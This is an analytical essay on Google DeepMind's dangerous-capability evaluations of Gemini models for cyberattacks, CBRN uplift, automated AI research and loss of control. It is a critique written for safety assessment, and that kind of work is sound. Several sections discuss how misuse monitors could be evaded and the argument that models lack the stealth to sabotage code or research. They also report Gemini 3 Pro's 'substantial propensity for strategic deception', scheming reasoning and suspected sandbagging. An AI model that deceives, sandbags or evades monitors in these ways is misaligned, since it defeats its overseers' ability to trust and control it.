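The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base such decisions on several kinds of evidence, since a single evaluation is unlikely to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. One method it describes is a controlled trial of uplift, like the one on biological laboratory work. Google reported no such trial for cyberattacks when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

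The forum also notes that simulated networks often have no human defenders. If no one defended the networks in Google's 13 attacks, those attacks were easier than real ones in this respect, which makes the model's failure more reassuring.

Gemini 3 Pro would probably have fallen short of the old standard of a tenfold cost reduction, at least for skilled attackers. To meet it, the model would have had to cut most of the cost of nearly every expensive phase, which is hard to reconcile with its failing all 13 complete attacks. Google's verdict under the new standard is also plausible, but saying that the 13 failures "confirm" it is too strong. Google kept its cyber mitigations because the model had met the alert threshold, so its safeguards did not depend entirely on that verdict being right.

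## The CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its withdrawal

Deep Think also set off an alert for CBRN weapons, which was more serious than the cyber alert because Google could not rule out that the model had already reached the CCL. Google had expressed no such doubt about Gemini 2.5 Pro in any domain. Google later rewrote the definition of the CCL, and in November 2025 it wrote that Deep Think had not reached the CCL and that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold.

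### Findings up to Gemini 2.5 Pro

In Google's earlier CBRN tests, each generation of Gemini gave more detailed answers than the last, but experts kept finding gaps that would stop an attacker from acting on the answers. Google thought Gemini 1.0 was unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm, and neither its own staff nor outside experts found anything worrying in Gemini 1.5 Pro.

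Google's June 2025 findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro were more concerning. The model beat every earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice benchmarks Google used. Google wrote that the model might lower barriers at several stages for someone with few resources, and that it gave "incremental uplift" over an ordinary web search, mostly by pulling together scattered procedures. Google still placed the model below the CCL because it did not reliably get a user through the bottleneck stages, the difficult steps on which a whole attempt depends.

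Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold either, so Google concluded in June that no model was likely to reach the CCL before the next regular tests. Forty-five days later, Google released Deep Think and could not rule out that the model was at the CCL.

Google ran its full tests on Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier ones. Version 2.0 of the framework provided for such testing when a model showed exceptional gains. But for CBRN, Google reported the alert and its doubt about whether the model had reached the CCL in the same document, so it had no advance warning.

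### What the tests of Deep Think found

Deep Think lets Gemini 2.5 follow several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google tested a preliminary version with a slightly different thinking prompt and different settings for long answers. It did not believe these differences affected the results much. Google ran the tests without the extra CBRN safeguards it later added for the release.

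Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all three outside sets of multiple-choice questions that Google DeepMind used. One was an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Another, LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers practical biology research, such as understanding laboratory protocols. The third tests knowledge of biology and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Google reported the average score over 100 runs, shuffling the order of the answers in case the model favoured a particular position.

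Google treats the knowledge these scores measure as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, but Google needs other evidence to tell whether a high-scoring model is dangerous. The scores were no longer low by the summer of 2025.

Some of that evidence came from open-ended questions that specialists wrote on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The questions ranged from what a layperson might ask to what only someone with a doctorate and years of experience could pose or answer. The specialists judged how accurate, complete and usable the answers were. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models on the same prompts and was sometimes more accurate. In certain fields, its answers were more precise and "practically realistic", but it did not consistently help with every bottleneck step. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google left chemical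 weapons evaluations to outside testers.

Google had reached almost the same conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, with the same wording about bottleneck steps, but judged that model to be below the CCL. The open-ended results alone therefore don't explain why Deep Think set off an alert.

Google added red-teaming by 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. They worked through specific scenarios that covered everything a poorly resourced attacker would need. Google chose scenarios where earlier results suggested the model might help most. It then asked the experts how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the model would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but they estimated that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with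 web searches. Google named this assessment, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert.

Google described the expert red-teaming as an addition for Deep Think and reported no such exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alert may therefore be partly due to a more sensitive test as well as a stronger model. If Google had asked the same 15 people to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might also have found substantial uplift in some stages.

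Outside groups were still testing Deep Think when Google released it. In interim results, they reported that the model was good at breaking down complex questions, planned better than its predecessors, and gave specific, sometimes actionable technical answers. It also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. This limitation is important because the CCL was about people who lack expertise, and they may be worse off if they follow an instruction they can't recognise as wrong.

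### Why uplift at some stages is hard to interpret

"Substantial uplift in some parts" of an attack is little evidence of how likely the whole attack is to succeed. In a hypothetical attack with five stages, an untrained person with a one-in-five chance of getting through each stage would have a 0.2⁵ chance of getting through all five, or about 1 in 3,100. If a model raised the chance to four in five at two of the stages, the overall chance would be 0.8² × 0.2³, or about 1 in 195.

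That is a sixteenfold increase, but more than 99 per cent of attempts would still fail. If this person cannot complete one of the other three stages at all, the chance stays at zero however much the model helps elsewhere. Google's threat models therefore concentrate on bottlenecks.

The experts' disagreement about the starting point matters for the same reason. One expert might put an attacker's chance of success without AI at 1 in 3,000 and another at 1 in 3 million. Even if both agreed that the model multiplies that chance by 16, their estimates of additional attacks could differ a thousandfold. The definition in force in August concerned a person's increased ability, so the sixteenfold increase was arguably what mattered. Under a definition based on expected harm, the starting point matters just as much. Google did not publish the experts' estimates of the starting point or the multiplier.

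### An alert reached and a CCL not ruled out

Google found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN because it had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages". Google had not determined whether the model had also reached the CCL. It listed the result as "More evaluation needed" in the results table and wrote elsewhere in the model card that it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the level.

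The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* confused the alert threshold with the CCL. It reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold and that this meant it could significantly help people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Google was certain that the model had reached the alert threshold, but had not resolved whether it had reached the CCL, the level at which it could provide that help.

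Google DeepMind added that such an attack is difficult to carry out and prone to failure, since it takes restricted materials and tools as well as specialised skills. The CCL already accounted for this difficulty by requiring a substantial increase in a person's ability to cause mass casualties. The difficulty was a reason to doubt that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but Google did not claim that it was conclusive.

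### The safeguards and the safety case

Google released Deep Think anyway, with safeguards suited to a model that might be at the CCL. The Decoder reported that only AI Ultra subscribers could use it, for a set number of requests a day.

Google's first layer of safeguards, in the model and the software around it, was meant to block answers that would materially help with an attack. Google said it could update these safeguards quickly if it discovered a new kind of misuse. It also monitored usage with an automated system that flagged suspicious exchanges, which people, including CBRN specialists, then read. If these reviewers found serious misuse, Google could disable the user's account. Red teams kept testing all the safeguards, including with jailbreaks designed to work on any question.

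The monitoring ran offline, after the model had answered. This let Google use slower and more powerful methods, but the monitoring could not stop the first harmful answer. Google argued that it could still rely on the monitoring because building a weapon takes a long time and many conversations, which gives the monitors many chances. If they caught a random 5 per cent of harmful exchanges, they would have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching at least one of fifty.

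The calculation is less favourable if the misses aren't random. A user who finds phrasing that the automated tier doesn't recognise could evade it on all fifty questions, and one who spreads the questions over many accounts makes the pattern harder to see. Google published no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how random the misses are.

The general safety tests suggest some drawbacks for ordinary users. Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while remaining safe. Google didn't say whether the CBRN safeguards affected these results.

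Google also wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. In doing so, it read its own rules cautiously. Google could have argued that no safety case was due, because it had not established that Deep Think was at the CCL, and a paid feature with a daily limit might not count as "general availability" under version 2.0.

### Security level 2

The other half of the response was protecting the model's weights from theft. Version 2.0 recommended level 2 for the CBRN CCL, on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and Google judged that its security already matched that level. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures RAND lists for each.

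Level 2 is modest protection for a model that might help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind acknowledged that a leak could be "highly damaging" but reasoned that people with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This argument is weak because the thief and the attacker could be different people. A capable criminal group or a disgruntled employee could steal and publish the weights, and anyone could use them from then on.

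Google has since moved towards this view. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+", which frontierrisk describes as adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples of these protections include background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response.

### What Google withheld

Google did not publish the details of its threat models, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, because a list of the scenarios Google's experts consider most feasible, with the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck, would help an attacker.

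The same reason is less convincing for other omissions from the card. Google could have published the experts' average estimate of uplift, or the range of their answers, without naming a weapon or a stage. It could have said what result would set off the alert, or summarised the safety case. Without any of these, readers knew that 15 experts had been worried enough to trigger an alert, but not how worried they were or how widely their views differed.

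### The November verdicts

Google settled the open question in one sentence of its Gemini 3 Pro report: "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met." The report doesn't describe the analysis or state who carried it out, whether the 15 experts changed their minds, or what the outside groups concluded once their interim results were complete.

The sentence resolves the doubt about the CCL but doesn't cancel the alert. Google still lists Deep Think as the first model to have reached the CBRN alert threshold. The conclusion about the alert concerned Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached the threshold "under the updated FSF".

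Google published much more evidence about Gemini 3 Pro than about its second look at Deep Think.

| Evidence | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Higher than earlier models on all three benchmarks | Higher on LAB-Bench, no significant change on virology troubleshooting |
| Open-ended questions | More detailed, sometimes more accurate; not consistent at bottlenecks | Accurate, but little that is new and too little detail to act on |
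| Red-teaming, compared with the web | Substantial uplift at some stages | Minimal uplift in all four fields |
| Outside testers | Sometimes actionable, with errors that only experts would notice | Saves time for trained users, little or no help to others |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |

The improvement on LAB-Bench was statistically significant and most notable in the questions on cloning scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change significantly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about working out why a complicated laboratory procedure has gone wrong. That is closer to what a novice would need help with, so the lack of progress there is reassuring and matters more than the improvement on LAB-Bench, though multiple-choice scores are weak evidence either way.

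In the red-teaming, experts could compare the model's answers with a prepared web summary. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the benefit was largely limited to saving time, because the model summarised public information efficiently but did not give complete and correct instructions. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but added little to what was available on the web.

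Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users, but was of minimal and sometimes negative value to less trained users. The testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. They also found its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift. Google considered both results consistent with its own.

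Like the outside testers, Google ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of the model. It ran only limited extra tests on the final version and saw no reason to repeat the full set.

Oddly, experts saw substantial uplift from Deep Think but only minimal uplift from Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model with better scores. Deep Think spends more effort on each answer, so it may have been better at the long planning that mattered. But the procedure had also changed. In August, Google asked its experts how much time the model would save, so their uplift estimates included time savings. In November, Google found that the uplift was mainly saved time and judged that this was not enough to cause severe harm. The prepared web summary may also have been a stronger baseline than an expert's own idea of what a search would produce.

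### The laboratory trial

Google also considered the preliminary results of the Panoplia Laboratories trial with novices. The full results appeared in February 2026 in Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The trial in that paper is almost certainly the one Google cited. A researcher who worked on it wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that Panoplia Laboratories had changed its name to Active Site, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the results, places Hong and colleagues at Active Site. The design also matches. The trial's participants used either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

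The trial ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Hong and colleagues report that the two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, so neither had a meaningful head start. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested how much the models could help people, not how often they would refuse. Hong and colleagues had registered their plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group.

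Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the group with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial is informative about absolute success rates but much less so about the ratio between them. If access to AI had enabled one novice in five to complete the sequence, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not enable even a fifth of beginners to complete it within eight weeks. But a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI having made success much less likely or nearly three times as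 likely.

Active Site reports a positive trend across smaller parts of the work, with the AI group doing better on 16 of 17. If these were independent comparisons, this result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the comparisons involve the same people, and someone who does well on one part will tend to do well on others. A few slightly more able participants in one group could put that group ahead on nearly every part. The trend justifies a larger trial, but it is not yet enough to conclude that AI helped.

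The trial is most useful as a check on the cheaper tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. If such scores translated directly into practical help, novices with models from the same period should have done far better than those without, but any difference was too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. This supports Google's view that high scores on knowledge questions are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

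The trial is much weaker evidence about Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. Google released Deep Think in the last month of the trial and Gemini 3 Pro three months after it ended, and Google acknowledged that the results were for an earlier model. Undergraduates with eight weeks and no harmful purpose also do not represent everyone Google worries about. A small group with some training, money and a year to spare might get more out of a model, because its members could recognise bad advice. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro found this difference between trained and untrained users.

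### The two definitions side by side

Google published version 3.0 of its framework seven weeks after the Deep Think card. The new version defines the CBRN CCL by expected harm rather than by what a model enables people to do, the same change it made to the cyber CCL.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
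| What kind of help | Significant assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Uplift in "reference scenarios" |
| What must follow | A substantial increase in "ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| Recommended security | Level 2 | Level 2 |

Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful applications. Reference scenarios are the specific attacks in Google's threat models.

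A model could reach the new CCL more easily than the old one in two respects. The new definition covers people with moderate resources, whom the old one left out, and it is no longer restricted to scientific protocols, so help with planning or logistics can count. The last condition, however, probably makes the CCL harder to reach. Under version 2.0, a model that multiplied someone's chances by 16 might have reached the CCL even if the person remained very unlikely to succeed. Under version 3.0, Google can consider how many people would try, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do.

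Google justified the change with the same argument it made for the cyber CCL, that the old approach measured capability more than real-world harm. Google DeepMind had already conceded the problem in version 2.0, where it described its CCLs as deliberately conservative and wrote that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. The laboratory trial strengthens the argument by showing how much measured knowledge and practical results can differ. New models would soon always exceed a threshold based only on knowledge, so Google could not use it to identify which ones needed stronger safeguards.

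The main objection is again that outsiders can hardly check the verdict. frontierrisk raises a version of it about the framework's later edition, whose two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice. The definition has included "severe scale" since September 2025, so the criticism applies equally to the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. The reference scenarios are also secret. "Mass casualty event" had no number attached either, but an outside expert could at least have tested whether a model made a poorly resourced person much more capable.

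Defining severity by expected harm also causes a problem when the worst outcome is very large. Suppose that an attack would kill a million people and that a model raises one person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. No laboratory trial could detect such a change, yet the expected toll rises by ten deaths for every person who tries. Whether the total is "severe" then depends on how many people would try, which is the least certain number in the assessment because there is hardly any evidence for it.

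### New evidence or a new definition?

The verdict on Deep Think seems to have come mostly from further analysis. Google doesn't state which definition it used, but it mentions the updated framework only in the next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably judged Deep Think by the definition in force when it released the model. The finding is plausible on that basis. Google had been unsure in August, the outside testers had already found errors that would trip up a beginner, and the preliminary trial results also supported the finding. But Google showed none of the analysis behind the change from "cannot rule out" to "not met".

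The new definition probably did more to bring Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold. Google had raised the alert for Deep Think because the model knew enough about certain scenarios and stages. By November, Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge was at least as good by most of the published measures, and Google attributed the lack of an alert to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". If Google had kept the old definition and the old survey, Gemini 3 Pro might well have set off the alert again.

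New evidence also contributed to the withdrawal. The finding of minimal uplift in all four fields would count against an alert under either definition, and two sets of outside testers broadly agreed with it. Google could have separated the effect of this evidence from that of the changed definition by putting Deep Think through the November red-teaming or by asking the August experts about Gemini 3 Pro, but it published no such comparison.

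Although the timing is suspicious, the cyber results make it less likely that Google changed the definition to get rid of an inconvenient CBRN alert. Google rewrote the cyber CCL in the same way on the same day, and Gemini 3 Pro still met the cyber alert threshold. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the new finding gave it little extra freedom in practice. The main differences are that the framework requires no safety case for a model below the CCL, and that the public no longer has a warning to ask about.

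Google's position on the CCL was the same in July 2026. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations. She added that, according to the evaluations Google runs throughout development, this had not yet happened.

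## Tests for automated AI research and for loss of human control, Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro set off no alerts for automated AI research or loss of human control. Google had less evidence in these two areas than for cyberattacks and weapons. For AI research, it relied on one public benchmark, on which Deep Think scored almost as well as a good human-written solution. For loss of control, it argued that the models were not capable enough to do severe harm in secret, but outside reviewers later found important gaps in that argument.

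### Why Google treats AI research as a risk

A model that does AI research could cause harm indirectly. Google describes four such dangers in its threat models for Gemini 3 Pro. Malicious groups could use the model to develop dangerous AI. Developers could come to depend on a model that subtly undermines their work. A country or company that has a model capable of AI research could gain a destabilising advantage over others. Finally, AI could advance faster than the people overseeing it can respond.

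Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for automated AI research than for any other domain. Version 3.0 of its framework sets security level 3 for the acceleration CCL and level 4 for the automation CCL, compared with level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind reasoned that a thief with enough computing power could use an automated researcher to quickly reach abilities far beyond those in the other CCLs. It also wrote that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4, so the recommendation doesn't commit Google to adopting it alone.

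The two CCLs had different names and definitions in version 2.0.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration ("uplift" in 2.0) | The model can make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, or has already done so | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Automation ("autonomy" in 2.0) | The model can do the whole of AI research at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

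The new acceleration CCL concerns what has already happened. Under a literal reading, a model that nobody has used for research can't have reached it, however capable the model is, so a test before release can only predict whether it will. Google also removed the example of a doubling, which had given outsiders a rough number to debate. The new automation CCL is ambiguous, because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. If it means at least one, the CCL is much easier to reach than the old one, which covered the whole research process.

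### How Google scores RE-Bench

Google tested for both CCLs with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. A human expert can make significant progress on each task in eight hours. In one task, the model must speed up a training script without changing the training result. In another, it must build a language model without division or exponentiation, which rules out the usual designs. Google left out two tasks because they require internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons.

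The model works as an agent, with software from METR that lets it write and run code. Google allows 32 hours per task, which it usually divides into 16 attempts of two hours each. It then places each result on a scale between two known solutions:

score = (model's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting result comes from a valid but poor solution that the model receives as an example. The reference result comes from a good solution by the task's author. A score of 0 therefore means no improvement on the example, and a score of 1 means the model matched the author's result.

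In a hypothetical task, the example script takes 300 seconds and the author's takes 100. A model's script that takes 140 seconds scores (140 − 300) / (100 − 300), or 0.8, and one that takes 80 seconds scores 1.1.

Google runs each task 24 times, draws many random samples of 16 from those runs and keeps the best score in each sample. Suppose one run scored 1.1, three scored 0.8 and the other twenty scored 0.2. A run can appear more than once in a sample, so the chance that a sample includes the best run is 1 − (23/24)¹⁶, or 49 per cent. The best score is 0.8 in 45 per cent of samples and 0.2 in 5 per cent. These best scores average 0.92, although all 24 runs average 0.31.

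A model can therefore come close to a human-written solution on this scale even if most of its attempts are poor. This is a sensible way to measure risk because a laboratory can also run an agent 16 times and keep the best result. But it works only if the agent can tell which result is best. In one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score, so Google uses the average of all runs.

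### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

Google reported in June 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 0.5 and 1.25 and beat the human-written solution on two tasks. In one attempt at the language model without division, it borrowed ideas from a little-used architecture called MLP-Mixer, which Google considered a non-trivial insight. The results did not reach the alert threshold, which was an average over all the tasks. Google had set it above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people unusually early on short tasks that need little background knowledge.

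Two months later, Deep Think averaged 0.96. Google DeepMind found it broadly similar to 2.5 Pro, better on some tasks, especially the restricted language model task, and worse on others. Google DeepMind wrote that Deep Think still lagged human performance overall, which implies that the experts in the original study averaged more than 0.96. The company also checked the transcripts for cheating, which evaluators had seen other models do on RE-Bench. It found no invalid experiments, and several high scores came from creative solutions.

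Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry, the task of speeding up a training script. It scored about the same on the other three tasks. Google wrote that the aggregate score was "still substantially below the alert threshold" but did not publish the score or the threshold. If the 2.5 models had scored 0.5 on each of the two improved tasks, doubling those scores would have raised a five-task average by 0.2, and Gemini 3 Pro would probably have averaged more than 1. The threshold would then have to be well above 1, the level of the human-written solutions.

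Luck can also raise these scores. In one transcript, Gemini 3 Pro planned a last call to the scoring program in the hope of a lucky result. Keeping the best of 16 runs makes a lucky score more likely, so small differences between models are weak evidence of a difference in skill. A doubling on two tasks is harder to attribute to luck, especially on the Scaling Law Experiment, where Google averages all the runs.

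### Do the scores rule out faster AI progress?

Google argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that performs poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But Deep Think's average score was close to that of a good human solution, and the scores were low only compared with a threshold above human level. The argument would be good if the scores were low by human standards, because a model that can't solve self-contained problems in a few hours could hardly replace a team that works for months on unclear ones.

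A near-human score on RE-Bench doesn't show that a model can automate research, because real projects need far more background knowledge and planning. Google's verdict on automation therefore depends mostly on its judgement of how these tasks differ from real research, which RE-Bench doesn't measure. Gemini 3 Pro's results on Google's 13 simulated cyberattacks support that judgement. It completed none of them from start to finish, so it still had trouble with at least some kinds of long, connected work.

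RE-Bench is less informative about acceleration because it tests a model working alone. A model that can't finish a research problem alone can still save researchers a great deal of time by writing and correcting their code. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind expected acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

However, speeding up one part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose that writing code and running experiments takes 40 per cent of a project's time. If a model halves that time, the project finishes 1.25 times as fast. Even if the model reduces that time to zero, the project finishes 1.67 times as fast, short of the doubling in version 2.0. A substantial acceleration would require help with most of the research process, which makes Google's conclusion more plausible than the benchmark alone does.

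Google also became more confident that its models had not reached the acceleration CCL, though it had no better test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered "likely no" to whether the model had reached the CCL and admitted that it had no dedicated evaluation for it. It gave the same answer for Deep Think. For Gemini 3 Pro, it answered "No", using the same reasoning from the same benchmark, although the scores had risen.

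The most direct evidence would be Google's own records of how much Gemini speeds up its research. Version 3.0 allows Google to base the alert threshold on such records. Google published none for Gemini 3 Pro, so its conclusion about acceleration is plausible but largely untested.

### The inability argument

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In version 3.0, Google has two exploratory CCLs for this risk. A model reaches the first if its situational awareness and stealth could together let it undermine human control, and the second if Google couldn't rule out that danger even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google calls both levels illustrative and has no rule for how much of this risk is acceptable.

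Phuong and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own when Google used it internally. The argument has four premises:

1. The main ways for such a model to cause severe harm are sabotaging code, sabotaging research and sabotaging decisions.
2. To succeed, the model would need at least basic situational awareness, so that it understood where it was running and what it could affect.
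3. It would also need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else.
4. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these two abilities.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the model needs to lack only one of the required abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach avoids having to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder. However, the argument no longer holds once models become capable enough.

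For the fourth premise, Google used eleven situational awareness challenges. In one, a setting makes the agent's output too short to complete its task, so the agent has to notice the limit and change the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of the 11, while Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 3. On the stealth tests, Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 of 4, which Google judged too few to reach the CCL.

Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better than the 2.5 models on two of the situational awareness challenges, but Google found no consistent improvement. Many of Gemini 3 Pro's scores across both sets of tests were lower than 2.5 Pro's. Google ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, as it did with the full CBRN tests.

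These scores show that the models were unreliable, but they don't rule out occasional success. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 attempts at eight of the challenges. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would also fail 50 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. If Google used such a model in a thousand similar situations, the model would succeed about ten times on average. But sabotage takes several such steps, and a failed attempt might expose the model, so a low success rate is still an obstacle.

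### The independent review

Barrett's six-person team spent about four months of combined working time reviewing the argument. Google clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. The reviewers praised Google for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests, but concluded that the argument had important gaps as a basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

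Barrett and colleagues found that Google had not defined "severe harm" or "internal deployment". Internal deployment could mean use by a few researchers at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who work on products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The two carry very different risks. For their own review, Barrett and colleagues counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

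They objected most directly to the third premise, that only someone with exceptional stealth could get past ordinary oversight and cause severe harm. They cited two accidents:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

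Nobody had to hide anything in either case. Someone with the right access made a change, and the normal checks failed to stop it.

The second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike shows that ordinary oversight doesn't always prevent severe harm. Severe harm is less likely because, as Google could point out, these were rare accidents among a huge number of harmless changes, and a saboteur would have to create such a failure on purpose. The premise still doesn't hold, because a saboteur with access to the right system might need only one change that looks like an honest mistake. The reviewers also found no worked examples or data behind the premise, only a short comparison with human employees.

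That comparison has other weaknesses. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can check. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Human reviewers get tired, and they come to trust a system that is usually right.

The reviewers were less critical of the fourth premise. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also objected that Google had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Google had by then looked for deliberate underperformance in the newer Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples, though the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial setting.

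Barrett and colleagues applied a demanding standard by setting out to show that the system was unsafe. They could not tell whether Google had used the argument to approve a release or only for research, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google alone. But they also identified a problem that better tests alone won't solve. The argument depends on the models lacking certain abilities, and Google is working to improve one of them, understanding their surroundings, because it makes the models more useful.

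### Strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro

Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro would deceive users or developers about what it had done, and whether it would sabotage AI research when it was not being monitored. They reported "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google did not describe the circumstances or say how often the deception occurred. It also did not name the testers, and the blogger thezvi wrote that he did not understand why.

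In separate tests, outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently complete complex, multi-step tasks. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way on its own, and Google's experts agreed.

Google accepted that deception could affect users in rare situations when Gemini 3 Pro works as an agent, but it considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. This reply is consistent with the inability argument, which doesn't assume that the model is honest. Before the finding, Google could also hope that the model wouldn't try to deceive anyone, but afterwards its case against severe harm depended much more on the model's lack of ability. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the same kind of claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro and found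 that the tests supported it only weakly.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in around 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and finds notably more reasoning about scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5 models.

Version 3.1 of the framework sets out what Google will do when the inability argument no longer works. Google DeepMind turned the first exploratory CCL into a Tracked Capability Level, with almost the same wording. Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider not only what the model can do but also how it tends to behave and how well Google's defences work. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning when it does high-risk work.

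## The Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025

Google unveiled Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (2025), and published a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities at about the same time. It had not done this for any earlier Gemini model. The report gives only its month of publication, but thezvi's *Gemini 3* had apparently reviewed it by about 21 November, the date on some test results in a reader's comment. The public therefore seems to have waited only days for the results, compared with 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

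Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the verdicts in a single table. The 25-page report repeats the table and adds the threat models, the definition of each CCL, the test methods, the outside testers' findings and an appendix on whether the model noticed it was being tested.

Version 3.0 of the framework did not require Google to publish any of this. Under it, Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and may consider telling other organisations. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a CCL, so Google went beyond the framework by publishing, although its 2023 White House commitment called for public reports on significant new models.

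### What Google counts as an acceptable risk

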